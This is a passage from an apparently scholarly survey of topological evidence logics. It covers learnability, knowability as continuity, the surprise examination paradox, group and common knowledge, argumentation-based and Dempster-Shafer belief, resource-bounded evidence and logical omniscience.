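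*A dynamic logic for learning theory*, by Baltag, Gierasimczuk, Smets and others, adds observations and conjectures to this logic. The formula [o]P means that if o is true, then P is true after the agent observes o. The expression L(o₁, …, oₙ) stands for the learner's conjecture after a finite sequence of observations. The learner believes P after these observations if the conjecture implies P in all the remaining worlds.

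To see how such a language expresses learnability, write [obs]P for "P is true after any further true observations" and ⟨obs⟩P for "P is true after some further true observations". Let P be a proposition whose truth does not depend on what the agent has observed. Two kinds of success then correspond to two formulas:

- P → ⟨obs⟩KP holds at every world if P is verifiable with certainty. Whenever P is true, some observations would let the agent know it.
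- P ↔ ⟨obs⟩[obs]BP holds at every world if the learner can reach a belief in P that no further true observation would destroy, exactly when P is true.

Learning in the limit concerns infinite streams of observations, but the second formula refers only to finite sequences. ⟨obs⟩[obs]BP means that there is a locking sequence for P, a finite sequence of observations after which the learner believes P whatever else she observes. For a particular learner, this may be weaker than success on every stream, because the observations may arrive in an order that never produces a locking sequence. But P is verifiable in the limit exactly when there is a learner for whom the formula holds at every world.

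The logic has a complete set of axioms. *The Logic of AGM Learning from Partial Observations* (2020) later restricted it to learners who obey the AGM postulates.

### Learning one quantity by measuring another

Scientists often learn about one quantity by measuring another. If the exact value of x always determines the exact value of y, anyone who knew x exactly could know y. But measurements give only approximations, so Baltag and van Benthem (2025), in *Knowability as Continuity*, ask when approximate values of x are enough to find y as precisely as one likes. They answer that the function from x to y must be continuous. This means that for every open set around the value of y, there is an open set around the value of x such that if x lies in the second set, y lies in the first.

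The area of a square depends continuously on the length of its side, so someone can find the area as precisely as they want by measuring the side precisely enough.

The price of posting a letter usually does not depend continuously on its weight. Suppose posting costs €1 up to and including 100 grams, and €2 above that. The exact weight determines the price. But if a letter weighs exactly 100 grams, no measurement can rule out that it is slightly heavier, so none can establish that posting it costs €1.

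At 99 grams there is no such problem, because the price is constant in a small interval around that weight. Baltag and van Benthem call a dependence *known* if it is continuous everywhere and *knowable* at a value if it is continuous throughout some open set around that value. The dependence of price on weight is knowable at every weight except 100 grams. If y has only two values, "P is true" and "P is false", the agent can learn from x that P is true exactly when the actual world is in the interior of P, in the topology of measurements of x. The interior operator is thus a special case.

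Continuity at a single point is not enough for a dependence to be knowable. Let y be 0 if x is rational, and equal to x if x is irrational. This function is continuous only at x = 0. If x is 0, precise measurements of x confine y to a small interval around 0. But every such measurement is compatible with other values of x, at which the function is not continuous, so the agent can never find out that it is continuous at the actual value. In the 2024 preprint of *Knowability as continuity*, Baltag and van Benthem call continuity at a point "too local" for this reason.

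Even when an agent knows a dependence, they may not know in advance how precisely they need to measure. To find the area of a square to within 1 square centimetre, they must measure a side of 10 centimetres to within about 0.05 centimetres, but a side of 10 metres to within about 0.0005 centimetres. If they know that no side is longer than 20 centimetres, a precision of 0.02 centimetres is always enough. Baltag and van Benthem identify this practical "know-how" with *uniform* continuity, in which a single precision works for all values. For the square, a rough first measurement provides this know-how by putting an upper limit on the side.

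At the other extreme, the exact value of x may determine y although no measurement of x gives any information about y. For example, an object's exact length determines whether that length is a rational number of inches, but a measurement gives only an interval, and every interval contains both rational and irrational numbers. Baltag and van Benthem call such quantities *topologically independent*.

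### The surprise examination

In a well-known puzzle, a teacher who always tells the truth announces that an exam will take place on one day next week, Monday to Friday, and that the date will be a surprise, meaning that the student will not know the evening before that the exam is the next day. The student reasons that the exam cannot be on Friday, since they would know the date by Thursday evening. With Friday excluded, the same argument excludes Thursday, and so on, until no day is left.

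Chow (1998), in *The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox*, notes that people disagree on how to formulate the puzzle. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández-Duque, in *The Topology of Surprise* (2022), formulate it topologically. The worlds are the five possible days, and the student can observe that the exam is on Monday or later, on Tuesday or later, and so on. The *Cantor derivative* d(A) of a set A of worlds is the set of its limit points, which are the worlds x such that every open set around x contains a member of A other than x. If the actual world is in both A and d(A), an agent who knows A can never find out by observation which world is actual, because every true observation leaves another member of A possible.

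Steinsvold had used the derivative to define belief. On the new reading, it expresses that the actual world is unknowable. In the puzzle, the observation "Friday or later" singles out Friday, but if the exam is on an earlier day, every observation the student can make before it leaves at least one other day possible. The derivative of the whole week is therefore Monday to Thursday.

In Jelle Gerbrandy's 2007 solution, the teacher means only that the date would surprise a student who had not heard the announcement, so the student can exclude only Friday. If the exam is on Thursday, the announcement is true when the teacher makes it but becomes false once the student believes it. Baltag and colleagues object that this reading is unnatural, because people who say that something *will* be a surprise normally mean that it will still be one after they have said so.

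On this second reading, the announcement refers to itself and means that the student will be unable to find out the date even with its help. Every day in the set of days on which it is true must therefore be a limit point of that set. Every set A has a largest subset with this property, its *perfect core*. To find it, we remove from A every world that is not a limit point of A, then repeat this with what is left, infinitely often if necessary, until nothing changes. For the week, this removes Friday, then Thursday, and so on, until no days are left, so the week's perfect core is empty.

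The student's elimination argument is therefore correct on this reading. It shows that a teacher whom the student knows to be truthful cannot make the announcement truthfully, as W. V. Quine had already argued in 1953. The student goes wrong only in a popular continuation of the story, where they conclude that there will be no surprise, stop studying, and are surprised by an exam on Wednesday. If the teacher may be lying, the student no longer has a reason to exclude even Friday and should study every day.

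Baltag and colleagues show that self-reference, which many philosophers blame for the puzzle, is harmless here by describing cases in which a similar announcement can be true. Suppose the teacher marks a point on a line and tells the student that it is 0, or 1/n for some whole number n ≥ 2, or a number from 1 to 2. The student can measure its position as precisely as they like, but never exactly. The teacher adds, "Even after hearing this, you will never find out exactly where it is."

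The student can first exclude all the points 1/n, since a precise enough measurement would single out any of them. With these gone, 0 is isolated too, so the student excludes it. The numbers from 1 to 2 remain, and the process stops there because every measurement of one of them leaves others possible. The announcement is true if the point lies in this interval, and it gives the student useful information. So the contradiction in the original puzzle arises because the order in which evidence arrives during the week leaves no set of days where the date could remain unknowable.

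## Knowledge and belief in groups

The surprise examination involves a teacher and a student, but the models so far represent only one agent's evidence. With several agents, we can also ask what one knows about another's beliefs, and what they know together.

### Several agents with different evidence

Ramírez Abarca (2015), in *Topological Models for Group Knowledge and Belief*, explains why it is not enough to give each agent an evidential topology on the same set of worlds and keep the definitions of belief and knowledge. All agents would then know each other's beliefs, know that they all know them, and so on. This happens because an agent in these models has the same beliefs at every world. If one agent believes P, the proposition that they believe P is therefore true at every world, and the set X of all worlds gives every other agent a true justification for it.

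To avoid this, multi-agent models give each agent an *information partition*, which divides the worlds into non-overlapping cells. The agent's hard information rules out every world outside the cell that contains the actual world. The agent also has an evidential topology, in which every cell is open. The other open sets represent soft evidence, which may be false.

Suppose Emil does not know whether Dora phoned Ada to ask about the letter. A world now specifies both the day of posting and whether Dora phoned. Dora's partition has two cells, "phoned" and "did not phone", and in the first she has Ada's evidence, "day 1 or 2". Emil's partition has only one cell. Dora believes "day 1 or 2" only at worlds where she phoned, and Emil does not know whether she believes it.

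A justification then needs to be only *locally dense* in the agent's current cell. An open set is locally dense in a cell if it overlaps every non-empty open subset of that cell. The set "Dora phoned, and it was day 1 or 2" is not dense in the whole space, because it does not overlap the open cell "did not phone". But if Dora phoned, she is certain that she did, so this cell should not count against her justification. An agent believes P at a world x if the interior of P, in the agent's own topology, is locally dense in the cell containing x. The agent knows P at x if this interior also contains x.

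In *Topological Evidence Logics*, Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández González prove that the logic of knowledge for two agents with topological evidence is S4.2 for each agent, with no further laws connecting what they know. They also show that the rational plane alone is enough to refute every formula this logic does not prove. On this plane, one agent has exact evidence about a point's vertical position and approximate evidence about its horizontal position, and the other has the reverse. Their proof shows that suitable partitions of the plane exist but does not describe them.

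### Pooling evidence can destroy knowledge

A group's hard information at a world is the intersection of its members' cells. Its evidential topology is the *join* of the members' topologies, the smallest topology that includes all of them. A group therefore has true evidence for P exactly when its members have true evidence for propositions that together entail P, so adding members never removes evidence.

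Group belief and group knowledge are defined as for individuals, but using the group's cells and topology. Unlike evidence, they can shrink when the group grows. Suppose a letter could have gone out on day 1 or day 2, and actually went out on day 1. One agent has heard a witness say "day 1", and another has heard a witness say "day 2". The first agent's evidence {1} is true and none of the agent's other evidence contradicts it, so the agent knows "day 1". The pooled evidence contains both {1} and {2}, which do not overlap, so neither set is dense. The group therefore believes only that the letter went out on one of the two days, and does not know "day 1" even though its first member does.

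This cannot happen with *distributed knowledge*, the standard notion of group knowledge in relational models. A world is accessible for the group only if it is accessible for every member, so adding members never makes more worlds accessible and never reduces what the group knows. This property is called *group monotonicity*. In the example, the first agent's accessibility relation for knowledge excludes day 2 when the actual day is day 1, so the pair has distributed knowledge of "day 1".

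Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025), in *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models*, describe a more striking case, in which a group does not even believe something that both its members know. A man stands trial for the murder of his wife. He intended to kill her and did kill her, and the model counts either as enough for guilt. The jury's foreperson and the detective have different evidence:

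| | Did he intend to kill her? | Did he kill her? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreperson | Yes: he had asked about collecting life insurance after a sudden death (true) | No: a friend gives him an alibi (false) |
| Detective | No: he has produced years of love letters to her (false) | Yes: a drunk witness saw him do it (true) |

The foreperson's true evidence of intent is consistent with the alibi, so she knows that the man is guilty. The detective's true evidence of the killing is consistent with the love letters, so the detective also knows that the man is guilty. But the alibi and the love letters together entail that the man is innocent. Once they pool their evidence, the foreperson and the detective no longer have a justification for believing that he is guilty.

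### Is the loss of knowledge a defect?

Several authors treated the failure of group monotonicity as an objection to this definition of group knowledge. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes defend it by asking what the members would know after talking to each other. They model this with an operation in which the members share all their evidence, hard and soft. Each member's partition and topology then become those of the group. Outsiders know that the sharing has happened but need not learn what the evidence was. After the sharing, each member knows exactly those propositions, taken as fixed sets of worlds, that the group knew beforehand under this definition. For this reason, they call group knowledge "virtual" knowledge.

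Their critics could reply that the members should share only what they know. The authors answer that people cannot do this if their knowledge is fallible. In the letter example, both agents believe that they know the day, and neither can tell from their own evidence which of them is right. If both report what they think they know, their reports again contradict each other. If new evidence can defeat knowledge, then evidence from a colleague should be able to defeat it too.

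This argument is convincing for groups that exchange all their evidence, but many groups exchange less. If the foreperson and the detective told each other only their verdicts, they would agree, correctly, that the man is guilty. They lose this belief only by discussing their reasons. So virtual group knowledge describes the outcome of exchanging all evidence, and it is not an upper limit on what a group can get right by talking.

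### What remains of monotonicity

Although group monotonicity fails, Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes find three laws that connect a group G with its members:

| Law | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Super-introspection | B_i P → K_G B_i P | The group knows what each member believes |
| Weak monotonicity | (K_i P ∧ B_G P) → K_G P | If a member knows P and the group believes P, the group knows P |
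| Consistency with distributed knowledge | (K_1 P₁ ∧ … ∧ K_n Pₙ) → ¬B_G ¬(P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ) | The group never believes that the things its members know are not all true |

Super-introspection holds because a member's beliefs are the same throughout that member's cell, and the group's cell lies inside it. Weak monotonicity holds because if a member knows P, that member has true evidence for P, and so does the group. Group knowledge, like individual knowledge, is belief together with true evidence, so the group knows P if it also believes P.

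For the third law, suppose each member knows one of the propositions and so has true evidence for it. The intersection of their evidence contains the actual world and is open in the group's topology. A justification for denying the conjunction would have to overlap this intersection, but the conjunction is true at every world in it. After pooling their evidence, the foreperson and the detective may therefore be undecided, but they cannot come to believe that the man is innocent.

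The three laws, together with Stalnaker's axioms for each member and for the whole group, form a complete and decidable logic for individuals and the group of all agents. This result does not cover the groups in between. Similar laws hold for those groups, and the full logic is decidable, but finding a complete set of axioms for it was left as an open problem. The logic of group evidence is complete and decidable for all groups. It has S5 for hard evidence and S4 for soft evidence, and both are monotonic.

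Adding an operator for evidence sharing does not make either language more expressive, because reduction axioms eliminate it. For example, if Dora and Emil share their evidence, then Emil and a third person, Fay, together have whatever evidence the three had between them before, because Emil now has Dora's evidence as well as his own. A group's evidence stays the same if none of its members took part in the sharing. *Virtual Group Knowledge on Topological Evidence Models* (2025), the master's thesis behind this work, also contains programs that check whether formulas about evidence are true in a given model.

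### Two ways to restore monotonicity

Ramírez Abarca restores monotonicity by changing the definition of individual knowledge. His models add a topology of *learnable evidence*, which includes the agents' current evidence and everything any of them could learn. An agent's justification must still consist of their own evidence, but it must also be consistent with all the learnable evidence in their cell. In the example of the letter, {2} is learnable, so the first agent does not know "day 1" even before talking to the second, and no knowledge is lost when they pool their evidence.

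The drawback is that one person's mistake can deprive a stranger of knowledge. The first agent has true evidence, and none of their other evidence contradicts it. They lack knowledge only because someone else has heard a false report. This is stricter than the defeasibility theory, which counts only truths as defeaters and excludes misleading ones.

Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández González leave individual knowledge as it is and change group knowledge. They adopt Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses's description of distributed knowledge as what a "wise man" would know if he knew exactly what each agent knows. On this account, two agents have distributed knowledge of P if each has a true justification and the two justifications together entail P. The combined justification need not be consistent with the rest of their pooled evidence. Each agent's locally dense open sets form a topology, and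 distributed knowledge is the interior operator of the join of these topologies. The complete logic of this account has S4.2 for each agent, S4 for distributed knowledge, and the axiom that the group knows whatever a member knows.

The stated reason is that we learn about the group's implicit evidence, not its implicit knowledge, by pooling evidence, and that misleading evidence should not affect implicit knowledge. The table below compares the three accounts for the case where the letter went out on day 1. "Nothing" means nothing beyond the fact that it was day 1 or day 2.

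| Account | First agent knows | Second agent knows | Group knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled evidence | Day 1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Learnable evidence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Wise man | Day 1 | Nothing | Day 1 |

If the letter had gone out on day 2, the wise man would know that instead, although the two agents' evidence and beliefs would be unchanged. He can know this only because he is told which beliefs are knowledge. The interior semantics had the same difficulty with the two tape measures. The wise man's knowledge is a useful notion for an observer who already knows the facts. Virtual group knowledge is more informative for the members because it describes a state they can reach.

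### Common knowledge

On the *iterated* definition, a proposition P is *common knowledge* if everyone knows P, everyone knows that everyone knows P, and so on without end. On the *fixed-point* definition, P is common knowledge if there is a true proposition Q that entails P and that everyone knows whenever it is true. Jon Barwise argued in 1988 that the two are not equivalent and that the fixed-point definition is the right one.

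The iterated and fixed-point definitions of common knowledge are equivalent in relational models, where an agent who knows each of infinitely many propositions also knows their conjunction. If every level of the iterated definition is true, everyone therefore knows the conjunction of all the levels, and this conjunction is the proposition that the fixed-point definition requires. In topological models, knowledge need not be closed under infinite conjunction, and Johan van Benthem and Darko Sarenac showed in 2004 that the two definitions are not equivalent there.

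For example, suppose a coin lies on a rung of a ladder that hangs down a shaft. Two agents each have, for every number N, a report that the ladder has at least N rungs. They can see only roughly where the coin is. The first agent recognises the top rung but cannot tell the second rung from the third, the fourth from the fifth, and so on. The second agent cannot tell the first rung from the second, the third from the fourth, and so on. In fact the ladder is endless and the coin is on the top rung.

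Let P be "the coin is not on the bottom rung". The report "at least three rungs" is enough for both agents to know P. To know that they both know it, they need "at least four rungs", because the second agent thinks the coin may be on the second rung, and if it were, the first agent would think it might be on the third. Each further level of mutual knowledge requires one more rung. The agents have all these reports, so every level is true. But no finite number of reports supports all the levels at once, so neither agent knows that every level is true.

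P is therefore not common knowledge on the fixed-point definition. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández González adopt this definition and show that it amounts to having a shared true justification, a single set of worlds that is open and locally dense for both agents. In the example, such a set would have to include a world where the ladder is finite and the coin is on its top rung. The second agent cannot tell this world from one where the coin is one rung lower, so the set includes that world too. The first agent cannot tell that world from one where the coin is another rung lower, and so on down to the bottom rung, where P is false. Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández González list several laws of this notion of common knowledge but leave open whether the list is complete.

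### Common inductive knowledge

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis argued that a state of affairs W, the *witness*, generates common knowledge of P if everyone has reason to believe W, W indicates to everyone that P, and W indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe W. What W indicates to people depends on their standards of inductive reasoning, which Lewis did not specify. In *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, Siddharth Namachivayam specifies them for agents who decide propositions in the limit, changing their minds as evidence comes in.

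Each agent has a *switching tolerance*, the largest number of changes of mind they will accept. An agent has inductive reason to believe W if, given some true evidence, they can start by answering "yes" and then decide W in the limit, with as few changes of mind as possible and no more than their tolerance. They can *inductively know* P if they have such a reason to believe some true W which, together with any evidence that gives them this reason, entails P.

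Namachivayam proves that an agent's inductive knowledge is the interior operator of a topology. If the agent's tolerance is zero, this is the topology of their observations. If the tolerance is one or more, the locally closed sets of the observation topology form a basis for the inductive knowledge topology, so all tolerances of one or more give the same topology. A proposition P can become *common inductive knowledge* if some true proposition Q entails P and is open in every agent's inductive knowledge topology. This is again a fixed-point definition. Namachivayam proves that his axioms hold in all these models and conjectures that they are complete.

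Lewis's definition is stricter, because all agents must rely on the same witness. Namachivayam shows the difference with a model of three worlds, which we can interpret as a bell that rings zero times, once or twice. Alice hears every ring. Bob hears nothing, but if the bell rings exactly once, he eventually receives a message. Let P be "the bell rings an even number of times", and suppose both agents accept only one change of mind.

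Bob can decide P by answering "yes" until he receives the message. Alice would have to answer "yes", change to "no" at the first ring and return to "yes" at the second, but she accepts only one change of mind. She can, however, decide "the bell never rings" and "the bell rings twice" with one change each. Whenever P is true, one of these propositions is true and gives her inductive knowledge of P. Bob cannot use either, because he cannot distinguish silence from two rings. P can therefore become common inductive knowledge, but no single witness works for both agents. If Alice accepted two changes, P itself would be a witness, and P could also become common knowledge in Lewis's sense. Namachivayam considers it an advantage that his definition does not depend on such differences in tolerance.

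He applies the theory to a variant of the *coordinated attack* problem, in which generals must attack together or not at all. In his version, scientists in separate laboratories investigate a hypothesis and may not communicate. Each can either affirm the hypothesis or suspend judgement, and can change their answer only a limited number of times. They want a protocol that meets three requirements:

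- Nobody settles on affirming the hypothesis if it is false.
- In every world, they all settle on the same answer.
- In at least one world, they all settle on affirming it.

Such a protocol exists exactly when some non-empty proposition W entails the hypothesis and every scientist can decide W in the limit within their tolerance, counting changes from their first "yes". The worlds where some protocol leads everyone to affirm the hypothesis are exactly those where the hypothesis can become common knowledge in Lewis's sense. Common inductive knowledge gives only an upper limit, but the protocols can reach it if there are finitely many worlds and the tolerances are high enough. Namachivayam also suggests a use in computer networks. If fewer than half the participants are faulty or dishonest, a majority vote among all of them settles on affirming a proposition exactly when the honest ones do.

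Lewis's definition depends on the agents' tolerances, which is an advantage for this problem because whether Alice and Bob can coordinate also depends on how often Alice is willing to change her mind. If she accepts only one change of mind, they have no protocol for affirming that the bell rings an even number of times, even though this can become common inductive knowledge. If she accepts two, each can follow their own method for deciding P.

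## Conflicting, unequal and costly evidence, and the ideal reasoner

Alice and Bob limit how often they change their minds, but are otherwise ideal reasoners, like all the agents so far. Topological evidence models give every piece of evidence the same weight, let agents obtain and combine evidence without using any resources, and assume that agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. Several extensions each drop one of these assumptions.

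### One report against many

The ninety-nine witnesses who agreed with Ada did not protect her statement from a single contradiction, because the model records identical statements as one piece of evidence. Different statements that support the same conclusion do not protect it either. Suppose a letter went out on one of five days, and four witnesses say "day 1", "day 1 or 2", "day 1 or 3" and "day 1 or 4". The agent believes "day 1". A fifth witness then says "day 5". Every dense open set must now contain both 1 and 5, so the agent believes only "day 1 or 5". The result would be the same if only the first and last witnesses had spoken, or if a thousand more had ruled out day 5. An argument cannot justify a belief if any combined evidence contradicts it.

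A modeller could distinguish identical reports by letting each world specify which witnesses are right. "The first witness is right" and "the second witness is right" are then different pieces of evidence. But if ten witnesses agree and one dissents, the ten reports still form one maximal body of evidence and the dissenting report forms another, and the agent has to respect both. Distinguishing the reports matters only if the agent later discards some of them.

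### Letting some arguments defeat others

*Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* weakens the veto by adding an *attack relation* between arguments, an idea from Dung's theory of argumentation. If two arguments are incompatible, at least one attacks the other, but the attack need not be mutual. Compatible arguments never attack each other. If one argument attacks a second, it also attacks every stronger version of the second.

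The agent first accepts all arguments that nothing attacks. They then add every argument that the accepted ones *defend*, meaning that each of its attackers is attacked by an accepted argument. They repeat this until nothing changes, infinitely often if necessary. The agent has a *grounded belief* in P if an accepted argument supports P.

For example, suppose Ada saw someone post the letter on day 1 or 2, while Cleo has only heard a rumour that it was day 3 or 4. The modeller can let Ada's statement attack Cleo's but not the reverse. Nothing then attacks Ada's statement, so the agent believes "day 1 or 2". Under the density definition, the agent would believe only "not day 5".

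If all attacks between arguments are mutual, grounded belief is the same as justified belief. The unattacked arguments are then exactly the dense open sets. Since these conflict with no other argument, they attack nothing and so cannot defend other arguments, and the procedure stops after the first step. Even when some attacks are not mutual, nothing attacks a justification, so an agent has a grounded belief in everything they have a justification for, and possibly in more.

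Closure under conjunction fails as a result. In the paper's example, Tom asks his colleagues about a new animal at the zoo. Some say it is a penguin, some a pterosaur and some a bat. Two colleagues he especially trusts say that it can fly and that it is not a mammal. The trusted statements attack the reports of particular animals that contradict them, and those reports attack each other. Tom also finds a living pterosaur hard to believe, so "pterosaur" and "penguin or bat" attack each other.

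Nothing attacks the two trusted statements, so Tom believes that the animal can fly and that it is not a mammal. Together these entail that it is a pterosaur. But "penguin or bat" attacks this conclusion, and no argument Tom has accepted attacks "penguin or bat", so he does not believe that the animal is a pterosaur. On the density definition he would believe nothing about the animal, because each of the three animals is a piece of evidence.

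Tom has the same beliefs as someone who gives "pterosaur" a probability of 1/2 and each of the other animals 1/4, and who believes whatever has a probability above 1/2. The paper shows that an argumentation model can reproduce the beliefs of any agent who uses this threshold, though some argumentation models have no probabilistic counterpart. The complete logic of grounded belief is KD45 without closure under conjunction.

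According to the paper, Tom is not irrational. He can combine evidence, as the topology shows, but does not believe everything he could deduce. This is a reasonable defence of the example, but it does not cover a variant in Shi's *Reason to Believe* (2018). There, "pterosaur" no longer attacks "penguin or bat", so Tom also accepts that the animal is not a pterosaur. Any two of his three beliefs are consistent, but the three cannot all be true. An agent who reasons as well as Tom would notice the inconsistency.

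Shi shows that closure under conjunction returns if an argument that attacks another argument's attacker never conflicts with the argument it defends. He also proposes a stricter notion, *full-support belief*. In Alexandroff spaces, the agent has this belief in P if they can strengthen every accepted argument to an accepted argument that supports P. Full-support belief obeys KD45. Under this notion, the agent still believes that the letter went out on day 1 or 2, since Ada's statement is the strongest accepted argument. But Tom has no opinion about the animal, because his strongest accepted arguments are "it can fly" and "it is not a mammal", and each of the three animals satisfies at least one of them. *Logic of Justified Beliefs Based on Argumentation* (2021) also studies a second notion, "fully grounded" belief, and compares it with grounded and justified belief in terms of conjunction,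 consistency and strength.

All these notions require the modeller to specify which of any two incompatible arguments attacks the other. The modeller may let the argument with a hundred witnesses defeat the one with a single witness, but the model does not derive this from the number of witnesses.

### Degrees of certainty

Dempster-Shafer theory gives evidence numerical weights. If a report of "day 1 or 2" has certainty 0.6, the theory assigns a weight of 0.6 to the set {1, 2} and the remaining 0.4 to the set X of all worlds. The 0.4 represents uncertainty about the report, not evidence that the report is false. The degree of belief in P is the total weight of all sets included in P.

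*Dempster's rule* combines independent reports by multiplying their weights, discarding contradictory combinations and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. Suppose Ada says "day 1 or 2" and Cleo says "day 3 or 4", each with a certainty of 0.6. They can't both be right, so the rule discards that combination, which has a weight of 0.36. After rescaling, the agent believes each statement to degree 0.375. If ten independent witnesses say "day 1 or 2" and only Cleo disagrees, the degree of belief in "day 1 or 2" rises above 0.999. Cleo's report therefore doesn't veto the belief, and repeated independent reports strengthen it.

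But Dempster's rule can go badly wrong when evidence conflicts. In an example by Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor gives meningitis a weight of 0.99 and another gives concussion 0.99, while each gives a brain tumour 0.01. The two diagnoses are consistent only if both are a tumour, so the rule makes the tumour certain.

*A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence* combines this theory with topological evidence models. In its main example, a car's sensors detect an object on the road and report that it is moving (certainty 0.9), that it is a motorbike (0.75) and that it is a pedestrian (0.45). The model gives every combination of reports a weight, which is the product of the certainty of each report in the combination and one minus the certainty of each report left out. The combination of "moving" and "motorbike" without "pedestrian" has weight 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.55 ≈ 0.371.

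The modeller then chooses which argument receives each weight. One option is the strongest proposition that an agent with only those reports would have a justification for:

| Reports in the combination | Weight | Argument that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.014 | Anything is possible |
| Moving | 0.124 | Moving object |
| Motorbike | 0.041 | Motorbike |
| Pedestrian | 0.011 | Pedestrian |
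| Moving, motorbike | 0.371 | Moving motorbike |
| Moving, pedestrian | 0.101 | Moving pedestrian |
| Motorbike, pedestrian | 0.034 | Motorbike or pedestrian |
| All three | 0.304 | Moving motorbike or moving pedestrian |

Finally, the modeller chooses which arguments may count towards belief. For an autonomous car that must not overlook a pedestrian, the modeller can count all of them. The car's degree of belief is then 0.90 that the object is moving, 0.41 that it is a motorbike and 0.11 that it is a pedestrian, which may be enough to make the car stop. A car that only assists its driver should avoid false alarms, so the modeller can apply a stricter standard and count only dense arguments. These are in the first two and last two rows, and their total weight is 0.475. After rescaling, the degree of belief that the object is moving is still 0.90, but the degrees for "motorbike" and "pedestrian"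 are both 0.

The zero for "motorbike" shows that the veto still applies under the strict standard. Even if the pedestrian report had a certainty of only 0.01, the degree of belief in "motorbike" would still be 0, compared with 0.74 if all arguments counted. The paper proves that, with this way of assigning weights, the strict standard gives a positive degree of belief to exactly those propositions that the agent believes in the original topological sense, so the certainties affect only how strong those beliefs are.

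Counting all arguments avoids the veto but yields only degrees of belief. To turn these into beliefs, an agent needs a threshold, and closure under conjunction may then fail again, as it does for Tom. The model also handles repetition only partly. It lists each report as a pair of a proposition and a certainty, so two identical reports with the same certainty count once. A modeller who wants to count both has to merge them first, for example by replacing two independent reports of certainty 0.6 with one of certainty 0.84.

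Degrees of belief are also hard to compute. Thirty reports have over a billion combinations, and the paper proves that the problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Density is much easier to check in a finite model. One only has to intersect all the pieces of evidence true at each world, and check whether every such intersection contains one that lies inside P.

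A degree of belief can also hide how certain the individual pieces of evidence are. In *A Qualitative Logic for Uncertain Evidence and Belief Comparison*, Özgün and Pinto Prieto imagine a health institution with highly certain evidence that one group of foods is beneficial, equally certain evidence that it is harmful, and less certain but uncontradicted evidence that a second group is beneficial. If the certainties are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, Dempster's rule gives a degree of belief of about 0.47 that the first group is beneficial and 0.6 that the second is, even though the evidence of benefit is more certain for the first group.

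Their logic therefore has one operator for comparing degrees of belief and another for comparing evidence. The evidence for Q is at least as certain as the evidence for P if Q's most certain piece is at least as certain as P's most certain piece, and the same holds for their least certain pieces. Oddly, a proposition can as a result have less certain support than another that entails it. For instance, if the evidence for "day 1" has a certainty of 0.2 and the evidence for "day 2" a certainty of 0.1, both pieces support "day 1 or 2". Its least certain support is then 0.1, while that of "day 1" is 0.2.

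### Evidence that costs something

The *stratified evidence logics* that Philippe Balbiani and colleagues presented in 2019 measure how many pieces of evidence, or how much effort, it takes to justify a proposition. In the original letter example, "day 1 or 2" requires only Ada's statement, while "day 2" requires both Ada's and Ben's. By contrast, the operators E0 and E distinguish only between using one piece of evidence and using any finite number.

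*Knowledge on a Budget* generalises the idea to other resources. In one example, a device outputs a stream of 0s and 1s, and the agent observes longer and longer initial segments. The resource is time, measured by the number of digits observed. A time n is enough for evidence U if some possible observation of at most n digits entails U. If the stream begins with 0001, three units of time are enough to learn that it begins with three 0s, and four are enough to learn that a 1 appears. Four are also enough to learn both, because anyone who has seen four digits has seen the first three.

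The cost of making two observations is therefore the larger of their two costs. In another example, a robot explores a network of places, and each journey uses energy. If one journey takes 3 units and another takes 4, making both takes 7. A robot with 5 units can obtain the evidence from either journey but not from both, so having evidence for each of two propositions within a budget does not guarantee having evidence for their conjunction. This problem does not arise in the stream example, because any budget that is enough for each of two observations is enough for both.

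To cover all such cases, the paper represents resources by a *semiring*, an algebraic structure with one operation for "a or b" and another for "a together with b". For time, these are the minimum and the maximum, and for energy they are the minimum and the sum. A *semiring-annotated topological space* specifies which resources are sufficient for each open set at each world. Its rules are:

- If a resource is enough for some evidence, it remains enough together with any other resource.
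- It is also enough for any weaker evidence.
- If each of two resources is enough for the same evidence, then so is "one or the other".
- If a is enough for U and b is enough for V, then a together with b is enough for U ∩ V.
- Some resource is enough for the trivial evidence X.

The formula F_a P means that evidence for P is available with resource a. The paper gives complete axioms for several logics with such formulas, including ones for justification and knowledge within a budget. Tracking resources makes the logic more complicated, since it has a separate operator for each resource and its laws depend on how resources combine.

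The paper does not assume that X is available without resources, because hard mathematical proofs require them. But sets of worlds cannot represent this requirement properly. Fermat's Last Theorem and "either it is raining or it is not" are both true at every world, so both are the set X and require the same resources. By the rule about weaker evidence, a resource that is enough for some piece of evidence is also enough for X. An agent with enough resources to look out of the window therefore also has enough for Fermat's Last Theorem.

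Budgets are more convincing as limits on how agents combine reports. An agent may have time to check an argument against each piece of evidence but not against combinations. *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence* suggests this limited check as a possible standard for future work. It takes less work than checking for density but does not guarantee consistent beliefs, since "day 1 or 2", "day 2 or 3" and "day 1 or 3" would all pass although they cannot all be true.

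### Logical omniscience

The example of Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates *logical omniscience*. In a topological evidence model, an agent believes every logical truth and everything that follows from any of their beliefs, because a justification for P is also a justification for whatever P entails.

A neighbourhood model in which □P requires P itself to be a member of the family can avoid both results. But if a semantics treats propositions as sets of worlds, an agent who believes a sentence must also believe every other sentence true at exactly the same worlds. Giving up closure under conjunction does not remove this problem. Shi points out that agents with grounded beliefs are still logically omniscient, since they believe all logical truths and cannot distinguish equivalent sentences.

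One solution is to consider both what a sentence is about and where it is true. In *topic-sensitive* semantics, every sentence has a topic, and the topic of a complex sentence combines the topics of its parts. To know or believe a sentence, an agent must have suitable evidence and grasp its topic. Someone who has never heard of quarks can therefore believe "it is raining" without believing "it is raining, and either quarks exist or they do not", although both are true at the same worlds. Siemers applied this approach to topological evidence models in 2021.

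The drawback is that belief now applies to sentences, or to sets of worlds paired with topics, so knowing which open sets are dense no longer settles what an agent believes. The repair also solves only part of the problem, because agents still draw every conclusion that introduces no new topic. If a child understands whole numbers, addition and powers, the topic requirement gives no reason to deny that the child knows Fermat's Last Theorem.

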